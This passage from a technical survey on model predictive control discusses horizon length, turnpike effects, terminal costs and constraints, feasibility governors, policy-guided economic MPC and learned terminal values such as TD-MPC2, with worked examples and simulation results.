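The drift at the end of the plan still has a small effect on the first input, so the state settles at about 0.047 instead of 0. With ten steps it settles at about 0.0015. Each extra step roughly halves the distance from 0 and divides the continuing cost by about four. Widening the limits to between −1 and 1 doubles the distance, because the plan can then end further from 0.

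Grüne found a similar pattern in a model of a chemical reactor that cannot stay in its lowest-cost state. The controller settled near the lowest-cost steady state, and its excess cost fell exponentially as the horizon grew from 2 to 20 steps. The proof relies on the fact that when the window moves forward, the planner can reuse its old plan and add one step near the steady state, at about the cost of staying there for one step. The average running cost is therefore close to the lowest steady-state cost if the old plan passes close enough to the steady state.

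### Why some plans leave and what stops them

A condition called strict dissipativity identifies problems with a turnpike. It requires a storage function $\lambda(x)$ for which the adjusted stage cost

$$L(x,u) = \ell(x,u) - \ell(\bar x, \bar u) + \lambda(x) - \lambda(f(x,u))$$

is zero at the best steady state $\bar x$, with input $\bar u$, and grows with the distance from it. According to the survey *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), strict dissipativity implies that an optimal plan spends only a limited time away from the steady state, however long the plan is. This is weaker than showing that the plan approaches the steady state exponentially fast.

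When the planner adds up $L$ over a plan, the storage terms cancel except at the two ends. Minimising the original cost therefore gives the same plan as minimising the adjusted cost plus a terminal cost of $\lambda(x_N)$. For the doubling system with cost $u^2$, one storage function is $\lambda(x) = -x^2$. The implicit terminal cost is then $-x_N^2$, which falls as the final state gets farther from 0, so the plan moves away from 0.

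If the state has no limits, this reward has no limit either. The cheapest plan is then to do nothing, and the state doubles at every step whatever the horizon. Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, show that a simple terminal cost can take the place of limits on the state. For this system, $ax^2$ works for any $a > 0$ if the horizon is long enough. With $a = 0.01$ that takes five steps, while any $a$ above 1 needs only one. (The true value function is $3x^2$.)

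Their general result requires that the sum of the terminal cost and the storage function is bounded below. The system then settles near the steady state, and a longer horizon brings it closer. For the system to settle exactly at the steady state, the sum must also have its minimum there, and the system must be able to reach it at a low enough cost. Grüne and Zanon illustrate the difference with $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + x(t)^3 + 1 + u(t)$ and a stage cost of $u^2$. With a three-step horizon, the system is unstable without a terminal cost. A terminal cost of $2x^2$ brings it near the steady state, which is at $x = -0.68$. A terminal cost of $x^2 + 1.36x$ brings it exactly to the steady state because this cost has the correct slope there.

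### Should the designer leave out the terminal conditions?

Grüne's main example for leaving out terminal constraints is a simulated swarm of 64 agents that move in a plane. The agents have to stay at least 0.1 units apart, keep below a speed of 1 and avoid three round obstacles. The planner steers all of them together with a six-step horizon of 0.12 seconds. They gather around one point within about 14 seconds and later pass between the obstacles to a second point. A terminal set that the agents could reach in six steps would be difficult to design because it would have to be very large and take account of the obstacles.

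Two features of the swarm make its short horizon less surprising. The agents can accelerate at up to 12 units per second squared along each axis, so they can stop from top speed in about 0.08 seconds, well within the horizon. The planner also gives the last stage cost 20 times the normal weight, which emphasises where the plan ends, although it is not a terminal cost in the usual sense. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) develops a related idea, in which the planner gives extra weight to the costs of several final steps. Increasing this weight enlarges the set of starting states with a stability guarantee, even if the rest of the horizon stays the same length.

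*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) gives two further reasons to leave terminal conditions out. A terminal set usually reduces the number of starting states from which the controller works, and a terminal cost makes it harder to estimate how far the controller's total cost is from the optimum.

Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, defends terminal conditions against the objection that most controllers in the process industries omit a terminal constraint. He replies that these controllers avoid all hard state constraints, because an unmodelled effect could leave the optimiser with no solution, and that it "makes no sense to omit the terminal constraint" while keeping other hard state constraints. He also cites his own proof that recursive feasibility under such constraints requires the plan to end in a control-invariant set, even if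 the designer imposes no explicit terminal constraint.

Grüne's logarithmic result is consistent with this requirement. If the horizon is long enough, the optimal plan reaches a region where the system can stay, so the terminal constraint holds without being imposed. The practical disagreement is about how the designer can know that the horizon is long enough. With an explicit terminal set, the planner checks this condition each time it plans. Without one, the designer needs a value for $\gamma$, which Grüne concedes is generally difficult to compute. He suggests using the theory to choose stage costs that work with short horizons, but this gives no guarantee for a particular controller.

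In *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability*, Schulze Darup and Cannon use a terminal set and a terminal cost to calculate a sufficient horizon, then run the controller without either. This simplifies the optimisation, but the designer still has to find the terminal set and cost.

Chen (2020), in *Stability of Finite Horizon Optimisation based Control without Terminal Weight*, points out that many engineering controllers are stable without a terminal cost, including those in all the case studies in Matlab's nonlinear MPC toolbox. Some have horizons of only one or two steps, for which most of the theory gives no guarantee. These examples show that terminal costs are often unnecessary, but engineers are less likely to publish controllers that failed. Chen's method uses no terminal cost but adds a terminal set that shrinks as the system approaches its target. In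 one simulation, this stabilised a one-step controller that had been unstable.

### Changing the horizon during the task

A fixed horizon has to be long enough for the hardest starting state, although a system close to its target needs much less. Krener (2016), in *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control*, proposes changing the horizon as the system moves. Ideally, the horizon would equal the smallest number of steps in which the system can reach a region where a simple local controller takes over. That number is generally impossible to compute, so Krener tests each plan instead:

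1. Solve the planning problem with the present horizon $N$.
2. Extend the predicted path by a few steps, using the local controller.
3. Check that the extension keeps within the constraints and that the terminal cost falls by a sufficient amount at every step.
4. If it passes, apply the first input and shorten the horizon by one step.
5. If it fails, lengthen the horizon and solve again. If time runs out, apply the latest first input anyway and use a longer horizon at the next step.

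The method still needs a terminal cost and a local controller, but the designer does not have to calculate the region in which they work. The test can also reveal a poor local optimum. If plans keep failing the test after the horizon has grown a lot, Krener (2019), in *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method*, recommends starting the solver from a very different guess.

In the 2019 paper, he used the method to swing a simulated double pendulum from almost hanging down to upright, which took about 80 time steps of 0.1 seconds. The horizon started at 50 steps and peaked at 75 with a quadratic terminal cost and at 65 with a more accurate polynomial one. At its peak, the horizon was almost as long as the whole manoeuvre, so most of the saving in computation came after the peak.

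Krener then added random disturbances. With the more accurate terminal cost, the horizon fell to zero after 64 steps, meaning the local controller had taken over completely. A disturbance later pushed the horizon back up to 15 before it returned to zero. The versions with a quadratic cost and a polynomial of intermediate degree both failed to keep the pendulum upright, which shows that a more elaborate approximation was not always better. The test examines only a few predicted steps without disturbances, so passing it does not prove that the local controller will keep the system stable from then on.

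## Terminal costs and terminal constraints

The designer can restrict how each plan ends instead of making the horizon long enough. With a suitable terminal set and terminal cost, a controller stays within its constraints and reaches its target whatever the length of its horizon, provided that the first planning problem has a solution. However, the terminal set may be small, in which case a short plan can reach it only from nearby.

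### What the ending must satisfy

The terminal set $X_f$ must be control-invariant, meaning that every state in it satisfies the constraints and has some permitted input that keeps the system in the set. A system that reaches $X_f$ can therefore stay there forever, so every state in it is viable.

The terminal cost $V_f$ must fall by at least the stage cost at each step inside the set. For every $x$ in $X_f$ there must be a permitted input $\kappa(x)$ with

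$$f(x,\kappa(x)) \in X_f, \qquad V_f\big(f(x,\kappa(x))\big) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,\kappa(x)).$$

Control theorists call such a terminal cost a control Lyapunov function. The rule $\kappa$ is usually a simple local controller. The designer needs it to check the two conditions, but MPC never has to apply it.

For the point on a line, suppose $V_f(x) = cx^2$. The minimum of $u^2 + c(x+u)^2$ over $u$ is $cx^2/(1+c)$, so the condition becomes $1 + c/(1+c) \le c$, which holds when $c$ is at least 1.618. The terminal cost of $10x^2$ in the earlier table therefore satisfies it. The condition fails when there is no terminal cost, and the one-step controller never moved in that case. The two-step controller without a terminal cost still reached the target, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

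If $V_f$ is never negative, applying $\kappa$ forever from $x$ costs at most $V_f(x)$, because each step lowers $V_f$ by at least that step's cost. The best strategy costs no more than this, so $V_f(x) \ge V(x)$ throughout the terminal set, which means that $V_f$ may overestimate the remaining cost there but never underestimates it.

### Shifting the old plan by one step

Suppose the planner has found inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that take the system through the states $x_0, \dots, x_N$, with $x_N$ in the terminal set. The controller applies $u_0$, and the system moves to $x_1$. One possible plan from there is

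$$u_1,\; u_2,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1},\; \kappa(x_N).$$

All but the last of these inputs come from the old plan, so they are already known to satisfy the constraints. The last input keeps the system in the terminal set. The next planning problem therefore has a solution, and by the same argument so does every later one, which is the property called recursive feasibility.

The shifted plan also proves convergence. Let $W_N(x)$ be the lowest cost of a plan from $x$, including the terminal cost. Compared with the old plan, the shifted one no longer includes the first stage cost, $\ell(x_0,u_0)$. It replaces $V_f(x_N)$ with the cost of one more step plus the terminal cost of the state after it, and the condition on $V_f$ ensures that this sum is no larger. The best new plan costs no more than the shifted one, so

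$$W_N(x_1) \le W_N(x_0) - \ell(x_0,u_0).$$

The optimal cost falls at each step by at least that step's stage cost. As in the last section, the stage costs must then shrink to zero. This brings the system to its target if the stage cost is zero only there and grows with distance from it. Without terminal conditions, the guaranteed fall was only a fraction $\alpha$ of the stage cost, and only for long enough horizons.

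The feasibility argument uses the terminal set but not the terminal cost, so the set provides safety while the cost provides convergence. For instance, the one-step controller that never moved was safe but did not converge.

Chen and Allgöwer (1998) point out in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* that the plans do not have to be optimal. If the solver starts from the shifted plan and never returns a worse one, the total still falls at every step. A solver that runs out of time or stops at a local optimum then loses performance but not safety or stability. But the proof assumes an exact model and no disturbances. If a gust of wind moves the system to a state other than $x_1$, the shifted plan may no longer satisfy the constraints.

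### A stopping distance for the car

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, brakes at up to 5 m/s² and plans two seconds ahead. The designer now requires that at the end of the plan the car can still stop in the distance left:

$$\text{distance left} \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

This set is control-invariant because full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop by the same amount. The table compares three plans that all stay clear of the wall for two seconds.

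| Plan | Final speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast for 2 s | 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m | No |
| Coast for 1 s, brake for 1 s | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 22.5 m | Just |
| Brake for 2 s | 10 m/s | 30 m | 10 m | Yes |

If the car follows the middle plan, it is 40 metres from the wall after one second, still travelling at 20 m/s. From then on only full braking is allowed, and the car stops at the wall.

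The new constraint removes the range in which the two-second planner found legal plans even though a crash was certain. A planner with a horizon of any length now finds a plan exactly when the car can stop, so the horizon affects only how well the car drives. If the objective rewards speed, for example, the planner may still brake late and hard.

The same method corrects the drone's three-step planner, which braked by only 0.29 in the first step and left the drone unable to stop above the floor. Requiring the plan to end in a state from which the drone can still stop above the floor raises the first braking input to at least 0.375, the smallest that keeps stopping possible.

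The terminal set is only as reliable as the numbers used to compute it. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a driver travelling at 20 m/s who starts braking 40 metres from the wall hits it at 8.9 m/s.

### How much the controller can lose

A stable controller can still be inefficient, but the decrease in $W_N$ also limits how much worse it can perform than the best possible controller. Let $J(x)$ be the total cost the controller incurs from $x$. Summing the decreases over all steps gives $J(x) \le W_N(x)$.

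Now take the best path over the infinite horizon and call its state after $N$ steps $x_N^*$. If this state lies in the terminal set, the first $N$ inputs along the path are a legal plan. Their stage costs add up to $V(x) - V(x_N^*)$, and the terminal cost adds $V_f(x_N^*)$. The optimiser finds a plan at least as cheap, so

$$J(x) - V(x) \le V_f(x_N^*) - V(x_N^*).$$

The loss is at most the error in the terminal cost at the one state that the best path reaches when the window ends.

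For the point on a line with a terminal cost of $10x^2$, each step of the best path reduces the distance to 38.2 per cent of its previous value. Starting from $x = 1$, the loss is therefore at most about $8.38 \times 0.146^N$.

| Horizon | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.22 | 0.224 |
| 3 steps | 0.026 | 0.0001 |

The bound is loose, but it shows two ways to reduce the loss. Lengthening the horizon moves the point where the terminal cost is evaluated closer to the target, where the error is smaller. A more accurate terminal cost reduces the error directly, which is why one would learn it from data. The bound does not apply if $x_N^*$ lies outside the terminal set, because the terminal constraint may then force the system onto a higher-cost trajectory.

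### The price of a small terminal set

The planning problem has a solution only from states that can reach the terminal set within $N$ steps. Requiring the car to be at rest at the end of every plan is also safe, since a stopped car can stay where it is. But the car can slow by only 10 m/s in two seconds, so at 20 m/s no plan exists, even if the wall is a kilometre away. The stopping-distance set avoids this problem because it contains every state from which the car can stop.

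For most nonlinear systems the designer cannot write down such a large set. Chen and Allgöwer's method constructs a smaller one around the target:

1. Approximate the system near the target by a linear one, and design a linear controller $u = Kx$ for it.
2. Solve a matrix equation for a quadratic terminal cost $x^\top P x$ that falls faster than necessary under this controller. The extra decrease allows for the difference between the linear and nonlinear systems.
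3. Find the largest region of the form $x^\top P x \le r$ in which the linear controller respects the input limits.
4. Shrink the region until the terminal cost also falls fast enough for the nonlinear system.

The method is called "quasi-infinite horizon" because the terminal cost bounds the cost that would accumulate after the plan ends if the linear controller took over. That controller is never applied, because MPC keeps replanning even inside the terminal region.

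They tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables and one limited input. The input limits alone allowed a region with $r = 12.5$. A cautious formula for the effect of the nonlinearity reduced $r$ to 0.025, while checking the nonlinear system directly gave 0.7. The region from the direct check therefore had 28 times the area of the region from the formula, but less than 6 per cent of the area that the input limits allowed.

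Increasing the margin in the second step enlarged the region at first and then shrank it. It also made the terminal cost steeper, which can distort the behaviour the designer wanted from the stage cost. A more strongly nonlinear system had a smaller region.

Chen and Allgöwer then compared three controllers from six starting states, simulating ten time units from each.

| Required ending | Horizon | Starts with a solution | Computing time |
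|---|---|---|---|
| In the terminal region, with the terminal cost | 1.5 | 6 of 6 | 570 to 859 s |
| None | 3.5 | 6 of 6 | 1,492 to 1,724 s |
| Exactly at the target | 3.5 | 2 of 6 | 5,093 to 5,729 s |

Without terminal conditions, the system was unstable at a horizon of 1.5, and the shortest horizon found to work by trial and error was 3.5. The terminal region and cost therefore more than halved both the required horizon and the average computing time, with little difference in control performance. Chen and Allgöwer concede that the comparison may be unfair to the controller without terminal conditions, because engineers have other ways to reduce its computation. The third controller's results show how restrictive a single-point terminal set can be, even with a horizon more than twice as long.

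Extra weight on the costs of the last few steps, described in the previous section, can replace the terminal constraint. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* proves that a heavy enough weight extends the guarantee to almost every state from which a plan could reach the terminal region. However, a heavier weight weakens the bound on performance, because a weight of $\lambda$ guarantees only that the total cost is at most $\lambda$ times the lowest possible. The paper's numerical example uses weights from 1.3 to 10,000, and at 10,000 this bound is almost uninformative. The optimal cost of the current plan, which the controller already computes, gives a tighter bound.

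### Moving the target closer

A system that cannot reach the terminal set around its target may be able to reach one around a closer target. *A Feasibility Governor for Enlarging the Region of Attraction* (2020) uses this idea in an add-on for linear MPC that leaves the MPC problem unchanged. The governor gives the planner a series of intermediate targets, each reachable from the current state, that lead to the real one. *Feasibility Governor for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) reports that this enlarges the set of workable starting states with a fraction of the computation that a longer horizon needs.

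The original governor needs an explicit description of all the states from which each target is reachable. Computing this in advance is practical only for small linear systems with known constraints, which rules out a drone that discovers obstacles as it flies. Convens, Liao-McPherson and colleagues (2024), in *A Terminal State Feasibility Governor for Real-Time Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the description with a simulation at every time step:

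1. Propose moving the intermediate target a little towards the real one, steering it around obstacles.
2. Plan $N$ steps towards the proposed target, with no terminal constraint.
3. Simulate a simple local controller from the end of the plan for another 100 steps. Check every constraint along the way, and check that the system ends close enough to rest at the intermediate target to be safe from then on.
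4. If the check succeeds, accept the new target and apply the first input. If it fails, keep the old target and continue with the old plan, extended by one step of the local controller.

The fallback in the last step is the shifted plan from the feasibility proof. The guarantee holds for an optimised horizon of any length, but the safety check still extends much further ahead. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, a five-step plan covers a quarter of a second and the simulation after it covers five seconds. Simulating a fixed controller takes much less computation than optimising over the same period.

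In a simulation, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to fly between distant waypoints among 15 round obstacles. It succeeded with the governor at every horizon tested, whereas ordinary MPC found no feasible path even with a 60-step horizon. The first waypoint was 9 metres away and the horizontal speed limit was 3 m/s, so even a three-second plan starting from rest could not reach it. The last waypoint was inside an obstacle, so the governor brought the quadrotor to the nearest permitted position.

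The last column of the table gives the reduction in accumulated cost that was still available from extending the horizon to 60 steps.

| Steps optimised | Average computing time | Longest computing time | Cost reduction still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (local controller only) | 5.5 ms | 17 ms | 68% |
| 5 | 9.2 ms | 29 ms | 55% |
| 15 | 22 ms | 255 ms | 17% |
| 40 | 58 ms | 811 ms | 4% |
| 60 | 79 ms | 1,740 ms | 0 |

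The governor makes a short horizon safe but not efficient. Only the five-step MPC version always finished within the available 50 milliseconds, and it lost much of the possible performance. Convens and colleagues also assume that the obstacles stay still and are far enough apart for the quadrotor to pass between any two of them. Otherwise, the intermediate target can get stuck.

### Constraining the first steps instead of the last

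If the designer already knows a large control-invariant set, requiring the next state to lie in it is enough for safety, and the plan can end outside it. From any state in the set, some permitted input keeps the system there for another step. The car's planner, for instance, could require only that after the next tenth of a second the car can still stop before the wall, and ignore the wall for the rest of the plan.

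*Constraint Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (Do Nascimento, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method with two horizons. The planner adds up costs over the whole prediction horizon $N$ but enforces the safety constraint only over a shorter constraint horizon $C$. The system must start in the invariant set, whereas a terminal constraint only requires that it can get there by the end of the plan.

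Ignoring the constraint later in the plan can make the controller react late. Do Nascimento and colleagues bound the resulting cost with a number $\beta$, where $\beta + 1$ has much the same role as $\gamma$ in the last section. The controller's total cost is at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimal cost of the first plan, with

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\beta^{C+1}}{(\beta+1)^{C-1}},$$

as long as $\alpha$ is positive. For $\beta = 4$, this requires a constraint horizon of at least 14 steps. For a given $\beta$, lengthening the prediction horizon doesn't improve $\alpha$ unless the constraint horizon grows too.

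In their simulation, a point with limited acceleration started out moving towards a forbidden region and had to go round it to reach its target. The table gives the total cost for different horizons.

| Constraint horizon | $N = 6$ | $N = 13$ | $N = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143.48 | 139.52 | 138.95 |
| 3 | 126.55 | 126.45 | 126.45 |
| 5 | 126.49 | 126.43 | 126.43 |

Extending the constraint horizon from 1 to 3 reduced the cost by 9 to 12 per cent, while extending the prediction horizon from 6 to 20 never reduced it by more than about 3 per cent. Extra constraints cannot lower a plan's predicted cost, but here they lowered the cost the controller actually incurred. A plan that ignores the forbidden region has a low predicted cost, but the controller incurs extra cost when it later has to change course.

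With $N = 20$, the bound gave no guarantee for constraint horizons below 8, although the controller worked with all of them. Do Nascimento and colleagues also calculated $\beta$ from the simulated path, so the bound could not have guaranteed the run in advance. The safety constraint in the simulation limited how quickly the point could approach the forbidden region. The safety guarantee requires that limited acceleration always be enough to satisfy this constraint, but they do not prove that it is.

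### Ending each plan where a simple policy would

All the terminal sets described so far lie around a state where the system can rest or from which it can stop, but resting is a poor strategy for some tasks. A battery held at constant charge, for example, cannot store cheap energy for later use. In *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, Msaad and McAllister (2026) therefore build the terminal conditions from a policy, which is any simple rule that chooses an input for every state and never breaks a constraint.

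Each plan must end within a distance $\tau$ of a central state $x_f$, and the terminal cost is $\rho\,|x_N - x_f|$. For the first plan, $x_f$ is the state that the policy would reach in $N$ steps. For each later plan, $x_f$ is the state that the policy would reach one step after the previous plan's last predicted state.

The shifting proof also works here, with the policy in place of the local controller. The controller drops the first input of the old plan and adds the policy's input at the end. The shifted plan ends exactly at the new centre, so the next problem has a solution. Because each new centre starts from the optimised plan rather than the old centre, the controller can gradually move far from the path the policy would have taken.

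Msaad and McAllister compare the controller's cost with that of the policy, not with the optimum. Suppose a change of one unit in the state changes the policy's future cost by at most $L$. Ending a plan at $x_N$ instead of $x_f$ can then add at most $L\,|x_N - x_f|$ to that future cost, of which the terminal cost already covers $\rho\,|x_N - x_f|$. The part not covered is at most

$$d = \max\{0,\ (L-\rho)\tau\}.$$

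Over $T$ steps without discounting, the controller's total cost is at most the policy's whole future cost plus $Td$. With a discount factor $\delta$ below one, its discounted cost exceeds the policy's by at most $\delta^N d/(1-\delta)$, which shrinks as the horizon $N$ grows. If $\rho$ is at least $L$, or $\tau$ is zero, then $d$ is zero and the controller's long-run cost is no higher than the policy's. But a very large $\rho$ or a very small $\tau$ leaves the controller little room to improve on the policy.

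They tested the method on a site that uses 40 units of energy every half hour and buys from the grid at a changing price. The site has a small battery that holds 2,400 units and loses little energy, and a large, less efficient one that holds 33,600. When full, the small battery can supply the site for about 30 hours and the large one for more than 16 days. Each plan covers one day in 48 half-hour steps, and the simulation lasts 24 days.

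The policy uses only the large battery, charging it when the price is below 2 and otherwise discharging it to supply the site. Policy-guided MPC had to end each plan within $\tau = 1{,}680$ units of the centre (5 per cent of the large battery's capacity), with $\rho = 1.5$.

| Controller | Total cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan for all 24 days | 50,527 | 0 |
| Policy-guided MPC | 53,245 | 5.4% |
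| Policy alone | 70,532 | 39.6% |
| Standard MPC | 78,104 | 54.6% |

Standard MPC almost never charged the large battery, because the small battery is more efficient within a single day and energy left over at the end of the plan has no value. The policy stores energy for longer but ignores the small battery and the details of the price forecast. Combining the policy with MPC removed about 90 per cent of standard MPC's excess cost, using the same one-day forecast. However, the price threshold of 2 gives the policy some information about prices beyond that day.

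Msaad and McAllister do not report $L$ for the example, so the theoretical bound may not explain this result. If $L$ exceeded $\rho$ by only 0.1, $d$ would be 168 per half hour, more than three times the controller's average cost of 46. They also do not compare against a simpler remedy, standard MPC with a fixed value on leftover energy, which was enough to correct the earlier single-battery example.

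## Learned estimates of cost beyond the horizon

In the last section's battery example, the designer knew a reasonable policy and built the terminal cost around it. When no such policy is available, reinforcement learning can estimate the terminal cost from experience. This can make a short horizon work much better, but the planner then relies on estimates that may be badly wrong in states the training data rarely covered.

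### Learning a value from recorded steps

Let $Q(x,u)$ be an estimate of the total discounted cost of applying input $u$ in state $x$ and acting well afterwards. Each recorded step supplies a state, an input, a stage cost and the next state $x'$. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate towards

$$\ell(x,u) + \gamma \min_{u'} Q(x',u'),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. For example, suppose the present estimate is 40, the step cost 3, and the best estimate at the next state is 30. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $3 + 27 = 30$, so learning lowers the estimate. The terminal cost is then $\hat V(x) = \min_u Q(x,u)$.

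The target is itself partly an estimate, but each round of updates includes one more real cost and so adds one step of lookahead. For the point on a line, without discounting and with exact updates at every state, the rounds reproduce the Riccati recursion's values of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.6. Training therefore performs in advance much of the computation that a longer horizon would require during control.

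### TD-MPC2

The best-known planner of this kind is TD-MPC2. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested it on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them, and trained a single network with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks.

The method learns an encoder that compresses each observation into a latent state $z$, a model that predicts the next latent state, a reward model, a value function $Q$ and a policy that suggests actions. It maximises reward, so high values are good. At each time step it does the following:

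1. Encode the current observation.
2. Draw 512 sequences of three actions, some of them from the learned policy.
3. Run each sequence through the model and compute its score, with $N = 3$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\, \hat r(z_i, a_i) + \gamma^N Q(z_N, \pi(z_N)).$$

4. Move the sampling distribution towards the best sequences, and repeat the sampling and scoring for six rounds in all.
5. Execute the first action and plan again.

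The last term is the learned value of ending at $z_N$ and letting the policy $\pi$ choose the next action. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives some indication of how much this term contributes. It kept TD-MPC2's trained dynamics but scored plans by their predicted distance from a goal state, without the reward and value networks. On two tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and swinging a pole upright, this planner did little better than chance with horizons of up to ten steps. It needed 20 to 50 steps to succeed. With those horizons, the version that observed the state directly matched the original controller's return of about 900, but the version that worked from images reached only about 550 and 400 because prediction errors built up over the longer plans. The test replaced the reward network as well as the value network, so the missing value function may not explain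 all of the difference.

### How much an inaccurate value can cost

Suppose the learned value $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $V$ at every state, the model is perfect, and the optimiser always finds the best plan. A bound on the controller's loss follows in three steps.

1. Let $W(x)$ be the lowest cost of an $(N-1)$-step plan from $x$ with $\hat V$ as its terminal cost. Planning $N$ steps ahead with $\hat V$ gives the same first input as planning one step ahead with $W$. Discounting shrinks the error in $\hat V$ over those $N-1$ steps, so $W$ is within $\gamma^{N-1}\varepsilon$ of $V$.
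2. The controller may underestimate the cost of the state it chooses by that amount and overestimate the cost of the best alternative by the same amount. Both states lie one step ahead, so the choice costs at most $2\gamma^N\varepsilon$ more than the best one.
3. The controller may make such a mistake at every step. The total loss is therefore at most

$$2\gamma^N\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma^N\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

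Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, not the constant that earlier measured how slowly a system settles.

| Lookahead | Bound with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Bound with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 18ε | 198ε |
| 3 steps | 15ε | 194ε |
| 10 steps | 7ε | 181ε |
| 20 steps | 2.4ε | 164ε |

Twenty steps of lookahead remove most of the possible loss when $\gamma = 0.9$, but less than a fifth of it when $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice in robotics.

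*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the bound that also allows for errors in the model and the optimiser. Without those errors, it reduces to $2\gamma^N\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^N)$, or about 1.1ε for ten steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, far below the 7ε in the table. But the proof, from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020), assumes that the controller carries out all $N$ steps before replanning. Ordinary MPC replans after every step, which gives errors in the value estimate more chances to affect its choices, so the weaker bound applies to it.

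Both bounds describe the worst case, and the designer rarely knows $\varepsilon$, because a learned value can satisfy the Bellman equation on the training data and still be wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an engine-replacement example with zero Bellman error and a large value error.

### When the planner collects the data

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its learned policy achieved, averaged over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high in all four tasks.

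| Task | Number of action variables | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

They attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the planner. The value function estimates how well the policy would do, but the planner chooses the actions that produce the training data. If the value function overrates a state that the policy would enter and the planner avoids, no new data corrects the error. The error can still lead the planner to choose badly later, when it starts from a state where the real reward lies beyond the horizon.

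Their remedy adds a term to the policy's training that keeps it close to the actions the planner took, which takes fewer than ten lines of new code. It more than doubled average performance on a set of humanoid movement tasks and improved it slightly on seven other tasks. A version that only copied the planner's actions did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it, which suggests that staying close to the data mattered more than the exact training rule.

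TD-MPC2 has some protection against overestimates because it trains five value networks and uses the lower estimate of two, chosen at random, in each training target (*Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, 2026). *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) adds protection during planning by lowering the terminal value when the networks disagree. Methods in the TD-MPC family also train the value network on both encoded observations and latent states predicted by the model (*EfficientTDMPC*, 2026), so the network learns from the kind of input it will receive during planning.

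Other recent work changes the search. *Dream-MPC* (2026) improves plans with gradients, and *DPMPC* (2026) guides the planner with a learned diffusion model. Neither change helps if the value function is uninformative. *SLOPE* (2026) points out that when rewards are so rare that no sampled sequence earns one, the learned rewards and values collapse towards zero, so the planner cannot distinguish good states from bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based methods for continuous control, but lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

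### Trucks in traffic

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned terminal cost on a simulated three-lane motorway where other drivers reacted to the truck. The planner chose the truck's acceleration and lane over one to five steps of 0.2 seconds each, using dynamic programming on a grid. The stage cost penalised small gaps, collisions and departures from 25 m/s. A neural network learned the terminal cost in advance from the same stage cost. The table gives the average cost per step over 100 episodes of up to five minutes and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

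| Horizon | No terminal cost | Learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 234,519 (86%) | 1,475 (0%) |
| 2 steps | 1,769 (0%) | 585 (0%) |
| 3 steps | 830 (0%) | 329 (0%) |
| 4 steps | 1,259 (0%) | 979 (0%) |
| 5 steps | 754 (0%) | 1,872 (1%) |

With a one-step horizon, the learned cost prevented nearly all the damage. Without it, the planner maintained its speed behind slower vehicles until it was too late to brake. But the controller with the learned cost got worse when the horizon was extended beyond three steps. The bound cannot explain this, because at a discount factor of 0.98 it falls slightly as the horizon grows, from 98ε at one step to 90ε at five.

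The best horizon is also uncertain. The learned policy had an average cost of 551 when it drove the truck without planning. The three-step planner's average was lower, at 329, but costs varied so much between episodes that the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. In a second test without sensor noise, the two-step planner had a cost of 257, while the three-step planner had a cost of 1,015 and one collision.

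Planning with the learned cost took 92 milliseconds for three steps, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for five steps without a terminal cost, because the network was evaluated at every possible final state. Hamze and colleagues conclude that the learned cost gives better driving with a shorter horizon and less computation, but these timings contradict the claim about computation.

They also tried estimating the terminal cost by simulating a simple driving rule after the plan ended. With a one-step horizon, ten simulated steps reduced collisions from 86 to 39 per cent. At every longer horizon, extending the simulation from ten steps to twenty increased collisions, probably because the rule relied on the poor prediction that other vehicles would stay in their lanes.

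The scale of the learned cost also mattered. Training was stable when the network's penalty on speed errors was heavier than the planner's, but the combined controller performed worse. The planner adds the terminal cost to its own stage costs, so both need the same units and the same discount factor.

### Rough ground and legged robots

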